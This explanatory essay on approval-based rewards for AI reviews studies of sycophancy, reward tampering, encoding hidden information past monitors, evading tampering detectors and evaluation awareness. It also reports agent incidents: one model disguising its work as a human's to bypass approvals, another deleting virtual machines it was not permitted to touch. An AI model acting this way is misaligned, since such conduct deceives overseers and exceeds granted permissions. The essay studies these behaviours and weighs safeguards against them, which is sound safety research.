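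Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily reduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small model with judges that emphasised these values and compared it with one whose judges played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often, which is a modest effect given that the values were chosen to produce it.

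Chatbots can also give people fake approval. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed the chatbot conversations of people who had gone through delusional spirals. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and in 3.6 per cent they claimed that other people admired the user or soon would. These conversations aren't typical, so they don't show how often chatbots do this in general. The invented admirers resemble the sock puppets an AGI might create to approve of itself, except that the user, unlike the AGI, doesn't know the admiration is made up.

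### From flattery to editing the reward

A model that learns to flatter might go on to tamper with its reward directly. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery of the user's political views. They then gave it an unfamiliar kind of task, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward.

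The model edited the code in its own favour in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 per cent, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A version without the special training never edited the code this way in 100,000 trials. At the trained model's rate, a system that ran 10,000 such tasks each day would tamper with the code about 14 times a day.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews this experiment and rates it as weakly plausible evidence that models hack their rewards. It describes the spread to an unfamiliar kind of cheating as striking, and notes that neither retraining the model to stop gaming the earlier tasks nor training it to be harmless removed the behaviour. Its main reservation is that the sequence of tasks was artificial, because developers would normally try to fix a task that rewarded cheating before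 training on the next one.

Some newer experiments make tampering easier so that researchers can study it. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do simple sums, classify film reviews and summarise news articles. In one condition, the reward was the grade that the model gave itself. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure. Any difference between the two must come from using the model's own grade as the reward.

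When Llama graded its own summaries, it soon collected a reward of about 0.95, while the summaries' measured quality fell to about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under an outside reward. Inflating grades takes no skill, because a model can always give itself the top grade, which honest work seldom deserves. Mistral also inflated its grades but still got about 75 per cent of its sums right. Inflation was much worse for summaries than for film reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

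Even when the model's grades for its own summaries did not affect its reward in the experiment, they were about 0.55 too high compared with the outside measure. That measure counts words shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can score badly on it, so this may explain some of the gap. But if the rest is sincere overconfidence, a belief-based reward, which would use the model's honest opinion, would still have been too high.

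*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) presents a test environment in which models rewrite the tests that score their code. The environment is designed to make cheating easy to see during training, and the paper notes that real developers could deny the model access to the tests. These experiments show that a language model will use an available route to its reward when training rewards it for doing so. They provide much less evidence about whether a model would look for such a route if none were readily available.

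Learning to cheat on some tasks can also change how a model behaves on others. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. According to a summary of the study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, the model went on to fake agreement with its trainers' aims in 50 per cent of responses and sabotage safety research in 12 per cent of cases, although nobody had trained it to do either.

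A broader worry than flattery is that an AGI that gained from running sock puppets might become less trustworthy in general, including in reports the sock puppets never praised. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In a follow-up at the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom found misalignment rates so low, with such wide error bars, that they could conclude little about one proposed remedy.

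### Agents that fake consent or endorsement

Language models now also work as agents that send messages, edit files and use other people's software, so they have opportunities to fake approval outside training. When judging a case, it matters whether a person told the agent to fake the approval, and whether the agent was seeking approval or only trying to finish a task.

In the closest case, a user asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to merge a change into some software. The model tried to pass off its own work as a person's so that the change would need fewer approvals, but a permission check stopped it. The user had not asked for the deception, which came from notes the model had saved earlier. The model was trying to get around the need for someone's consent, but that consent was a formal step required to finish the task, and nothing suggests that a reviewer's opinion of the model influenced its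 behavior.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which reports the model's safety tests, describes a different problem with consent, in which the model applied a user's permission to something it didn't cover. In a simulation of work inside the company, a user allowed the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, and later admitted that some unsaved work might be lost. Again, no one told it to do this, and it appears to have been trying to complete the job.

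*Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects many more examples of agents misbehaving, including 21 from Anthropic's recent system cards. It also mentions more than 100 test-task solutions that its compilers judged to be cheating. An agent that cheats on a test is trying to pass, and passing earns it a good score whether or not anybody admires it.

The behavior closest to managing an audience appears in staged tests. In 2026, Anthropic published case studies of models from several companies in which an agent acted against its user's instructions, for example by shaping an evaluation or steering a human colleague. The agent influenced the people or processes that would judge something, but its motive could be to protect another model, which has little to do with being liked.

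None of these cases clearly shows an agent faking approval because it wanted approval, and none shows an agent voting for itself or opening accounts to praise its own work. Their absence is weak evidence about an approval-driven AGI, because developers mostly reward today's agents for finishing tasks, and these agents were trying to finish them. An agent that wanted the good opinion of 20 officials would have a reason to fake an endorsement even after the task was done.

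## Choose safeguards and test them

Designers who want to use an approval reward can change how they collect feedback, how far ahead the AGI plans, whose opinion counts and when the reward may change. Each change deals with only some of the counterfeits, and makes the AGI less useful or takes extra effort.

### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

An agent that corrupts its own ratings normally learns to do it again, because the corrupted rating arrives just after the action that caused it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action the agent takes from the action its supervisor rates. At each step, the agent independently picks two actions using the same policy. It carries out one and asks its supervisor to rate the other. Training then strengthens or weakens only the rated action.

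Suppose that honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but that tampering makes every rating read 10. Ordinary training favours tampering by 10 to 1. Now suppose that the AGI uses decoupled approval and currently tampers 10 per cent of the time. Whichever action it asks about, there is a 10 per cent chance that the action it carries out has set the reading to 10. The average readings are

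honest work: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9

tampering: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0.

Training now favours honest work, and tampering becomes rarer, although nobody had to notice it.

This works only if tampering affects the ratings of all actions alike. Uesato and colleagues prove their results for corruption that adds the same amount to every rating in a given situation, and they think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails when an action raises only its own rating. For example, if honest work has an average rating of 1 and tampering changes only the ratings for tampering, setting them to 10, then an AGI that tampers 10 per cent of the time gives tampering an average rating of 0.1 × 10 = 1, the same as honest work. An AGI that tampers less often than that will learn to stop, and one that tampers more often will learn to do it constantly. So the designers would have to start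 with an AGI that rarely tampers.

With decoupling, the report-writing AGI would send the officials one report and ask them to rate another that it might have sent. It would gain nothing by drugging them so that they approved of everything, or by creating sock puppets to praise whatever it does, because good and bad reports would get equally higher ratings. But a slanted report is just as convincing when the AGI only proposes it, so decoupling doesn't protect observers from being deceived.

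Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The agent receives feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it can push. An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered with the blocks in 78 per cent of episodes and collected hardly any apples. An agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered in 18 per cent, and a decoupled one in 6 per cent. An agent trained on the true reward, which gained nothing by moving the blocks, also moved them in 6 per cent of episodes, so the decoupled agent's remaining tampering was probably accidental.

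The approval in this experiment came from a network that already knew how to do the task. Human officials would have to rate reports that nobody sent and imagine what would have followed, which is harder than rating real ones. The agents also needed about 100 million steps of experience.

### Short-sighted training

Most of the improvement in the apple world came from having the agent learn from one action at a time, rather than from decoupling. The agent that tampered in 18 per cent of episodes learned this way, so it disturbed the blocks when it happened to pass them but had no incentive to seek them out. MONA relies on the same effect, and any foresight comes from the overseer's approval.

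Suppose the report-writing AGI can spend this month on a good report, which is worth 1 now, or on lobbying to relax the officials' standards, which is worth nothing now but adds 0.5 to each of the next 12 reports. Under ordinary training, lobbying earns a total of 6. Under MONA, it earns only the overseer's approval, so the AGI writes the report unless the overseer approves of lobbying.

*MONA* tries this in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned reward for passing its own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The MONA version earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

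In another setting, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. Nationality predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the model learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, which conveyed nationality without the monitor catching it.

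The third setting is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole, but can score twice by first blocking the camera that watches the hole. In the released data that Heath examined, the agent used this trick 91.5 per cent of the time after ordinary training. With MONA and an ideal overseer, it never used the trick and behaved as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

Real designers won't have an ideal overseer. Heath replaced it with classifiers trained on examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best agent never cheated either, but it did the job properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original work. We therefore can't tell whether a well-trained agent would have found a way to fool the classifier.

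MONA's protection also depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. When the researchers based approval on how a frozen copy of the model then decided the loan, the coded descriptions came back.

Even when MONA works as intended, it doesn't prevent flattery or slanted reports that impress people straight away, because the AI still has a reason to make its overseer think that an action will turn out well. Like Christiano's Arthur, the AI also gives up good strategies that its overseer wouldn't recognise. Byrnes has a similar concern in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, where he rules MONA out mainly because he doubts that it would produce a capable enough AI.

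A short horizon can create bad incentives as well as remove them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to use clickbait that a longer horizon would remove. To correct for this, MONA's overseer would have to foresee the loss of trust and give clickbait a lower score.

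### Crediting only uninfluenced approval

Another option is to let the AGI plan far ahead but give it no credit for changing its audience. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs might be. The agent scores each action as if the delicate part would develop the way it would under some default action.

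In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10, but a person is blocking it, and the long route is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific agent scores the short route as if the person were still there, which makes it worth nothing, so it takes the long route. If the person has already fallen into the river for some other reason, it takes the short route.

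In the report-writer example, the designers could treat the officials' standards as the delicate part. If the AGI has softened reader 14's standards until she gives a sloppy report 0.9, it still receives only the 0.3 she would have given under her old standards. This removes its reason to alter observers. If the designers also treat who is in the audience as delicate, the AGI has no reason to bring in flatterers. An official whose standards haven't changed can still be wrong about the dam, so the AGI could still gain approval by deceiving her.

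The drawback is that the AGI gets no credit for good influence either. Suppose it teaches reader 14 a better statistical method, and she then gives 0.9 to a report that uses the method, which she would have given 0.3 before. These are the same scores as for the sloppy report, so the AGI again receives 0.3. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone can retell an example of sinister influence so that it sounds welcome without changing the mathematics.

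"Uninfluenced" is also hard to define. Carroll and colleagues compare a person's preferences with those they would have developed if the AI had done nothing. In one of their examples, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He hates the first conspiracy video, which scores -100, but it changes his preferences so that he values each later one at 100. If the system adds up what Bob feels at each moment, converting him produces a net gain by the third video. Judging everything by his original preferences prevents that, but if he was a conspiracy theorist to begin with, that rule favors keeping him one.

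"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits bad influence or is too cautious. One objective accepts a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would like it at least as much as doing nothing. In several of the paper's examples, doing nothing is the only plan that qualifies.

Even inaction is hard to define for an AGI that has worked in the same office for years, because without the AGI the officials might have hired a consultant or read nothing. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) approximates having no recommender with one that picks at random, and accepts that this will penalise some harmless changes. The equivalent here might be to imagine that the officials had received old reports drawn at random from the archive.

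Whatever baseline the designers choose, they will probably need a simulation of the officials to apply it because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, experiments alone can't measure the effects their method needs beyond a single step. Removing an agent's motive to influence people also doesn't stop it from influencing them. In the researchers' simulation of a recommender, users came to like whatever they saw, so their tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Farquhar and colleagues treat decoupled approval and planning with the current reward function as special cases of their method, so those safeguards also depend on the side effects being harmless.

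### Choosing the approvers and updating the reward

The designers of a brain-like AGI could choose whom it admires. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests using ordinary video classifiers to pick out the right people. It contrasts this with parents, who can't choose their teenagers' heroes. If the classifier accepts only Hugh, the AGI gains nothing from the admiration of strangers or of its own copies. If such choices work at all, Byrnes expects them to survive the AGI's ability to modify itself, but he says he hasn't thought about this very carefully.

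An AGI that can generate video could also generate a fake Hugh. According to *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, trained classifiers are known to give odd results on unfamiliar inputs, and a reinforcement learner will find and exploit those inputs. The designers could penalise anything unfamiliar, but that would also discourage new ideas. The classifier also doesn't control how the AGI wins the real Hugh's approval, which is one reason Byrnes prefers pride that grows out of a liking for the truth.

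The designers must also decide whether the reward should keep learning, which is the updating dilemma described earlier. Suppose that in ten years Hugh sends all his comments through an AI assistant that words them warmly. If the AGI's reactions are still updating, it may come to value the assistant's warm wording and start trying to influence the assistant instead of Hugh. If the designers froze the reactions at the start, the AGI may not react to the assistant's messages, and so miss most of what Hugh thinks.

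A frozen reward can also become outdated without new technology. Byrnes thinks an AGI could change its basic concepts just by reasoning carefully about philosophy. He sees a similar dilemma about values. If designers fix no values, they can't predict what the AGI will want later, but if they fix some, they rule out moral progress and build a brittle system.

For a while he rejected every plan because of one side of a dilemma or the other, and he began to suspect that no solution existed. He now accepts both dilemmas as unavoidable and hopes to postpone some of the difficulty by having the AGI advise people before it transforms the world. He also expects an AGI with foresight to protect the values that matter to it, which helps only if it has good values by then.

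A compromise would be to update the reward at fixed intervals, after people have inspected what it now counts as approval. This would slow gaming, but the inspectors might include officials who had been reading the AGI's reports for years, which could have influenced their judgment.

### Reading beliefs without teaching concealment

A belief-based reward requires a way to read the AGI's beliefs, and training on those readings could change the readings without changing what the AGI does. *MONA* describes a similar risk with a scanner that checks an AI's outgoing code. If developers penalise the AI whenever the scanner finds malicious code, the AI might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

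Something similar could happen if designers penalised the report-writer for thinking about sock puppets. It might give up the sock puppets, or it might come to think of them as "outreach accounts", which the reader of its beliefs wouldn't recognise as sock puppets. A reward for sincerity has the same weakness, because the reward goes to any AGI whose internal activity looks sincere to the reader.

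The comparison is imperfect. An AI can compress malicious code and still use it, but an AGI needs accurate beliefs to act. If it forgot that it runs account 613, it would soon make mistakes with the account. In a brain-like design, the world-model also learns mostly from failed predictions, so a reward has less direct influence on beliefs than on actions. An AI that trains against a scanner does better by hiding something, whereas a belief-based reward is higher when the AGI thinks people admire it. The AGI is therefore more likely to overestimate approval than to hide something.

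Concealment can occur without a penalty. In *MONA*'s loan experiment, the researchers once reversed the monitor by mistake, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model still avoided mentioning nationality explicitly and coded it in its descriptions, probably because it already tended to avoid the subject.

One precaution is to build two readers, use one to compute the reward, and keep the other out of training. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that flagged 98 per cent of a separate tampering agent's episodes. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. A second reader would take more work to build, and it would become somewhat less useful each time the designers retrained an AGI that had failed its check.

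### A test with rival offers

Designers can try out these ideas on a simulated agent before any real official depends on it. Suppose that a simulated office has 20 officials, 12 who approve of the agent (1 each) and 8 who are undecided (0 each). The agent can do honest work, which will win over 4 of the undecided officials, or accept one of these offers:

- **Sock puppets:** it opens 1,000 accounts that praise it and that no official will ever see.
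- **Flatterers:** it replaces the 8 undecided officials with enthusiasts, who count in full.
- **Deception:** it sends a slanted report that wins over 6 officials, with no chance of exposure.
- **Self-editing:** it makes itself certain that all 20 officials approve.

The cue-based agent counts messages of praise, one from each approving official or account. The belief-based agent uses its present estimate of what the officials will feel. The approval-directed agent judges each plan by how today's officials would rate it if they fully understood it. The table gives the choice each agent should make, then its gains from the offer and from honest work, in that order.

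| Offer | Cue-based | Belief-based | Approval-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock puppets | Accepts (1,000 against 4) | Works honestly (0 against 4) | Works honestly |
| Flatterers | Accepts (8 against 4) | Accepts (8 against 4) | Works honestly |
| Deception | Accepts (6 against 4) | Accepts (6 against 4) | Works honestly |
| Self-editing | Works honestly (0 against 4) | Works honestly (0 against 4) | Works honestly |

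A different choice would help the designers find the fault. If the belief-based agent edits itself, it probably scores plans by its future belief, which gives the edit a score of 8. If the approval-directed agent accepts anything in the table, its model of the officials is probably wrong. The designers could also add the honest test described earlier.

Testers would learn more by varying the number of sock puppets they offer. If a belief-based agent prefers four real admirers to 300 sock puppets but switches when offered more than 400, its reward machinery must be wrongly counting each fake account as about 1 per cent of an admirer.

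They could also give the deception a chance *q* of exposure, after which all 20 officials would turn against the agent and its reward would fall from 12 to −20. Deception then beats honest work when

6(1 − q) − 32q > 4,

that is, when *q* is below about 5 per cent. An agent that wants only the officials' good opinion should switch to honest work near that point. One with strong enough pride in its honesty should refuse even when *q* is zero.

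### Why a pass in a sandbox isn't enough

A clever belief-based agent might realise that the simulated officials have no minds. It would then see no value in honest work, and its choices would reveal little about how it would treat real people. The designers could set the reward system to count simulated officials as people, but then they would be testing a detector that accepts fakes.

An agent can also pass a test because it is incompetent. In Heath's experiment, the agent with the learned overseer never blocked the camera, but it rarely did its job. A pass should count only if the agent does the honest work well and can carry out the counterfeits when testers tell it to.

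Even a capable agent's clean test record gives only limited assurance. If the agent refuses 3,000 counterfeit offers in a row, the designers can be about 95 per cent confident that it would accept fewer than one in 1,000 offers of the same kind, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An AGI that had 10,000 such chances a day might still take nearly 10 of them. Many of its real chances would also be unlike anything in the test.

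The AGI might also recognise the test. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes expects very powerful AIs to be able to tell a honeypot from a real opportunity. Developers already have to consider whether models behave differently when tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

An agent could pass the test without recognising anything, just because it isn't yet good at lying. If its lies have a 20 per cent chance of exposure, it will choose honest work in every trial, since deception is worthwhile only when that risk is below about 5 per cent. A more capable version with the same desires might reduce the risk to 2 per cent and start to deceive. The designers should therefore repeat the test after every large gain in capability, and include trials in which the agent has good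 reason to believe that nobody could find out.
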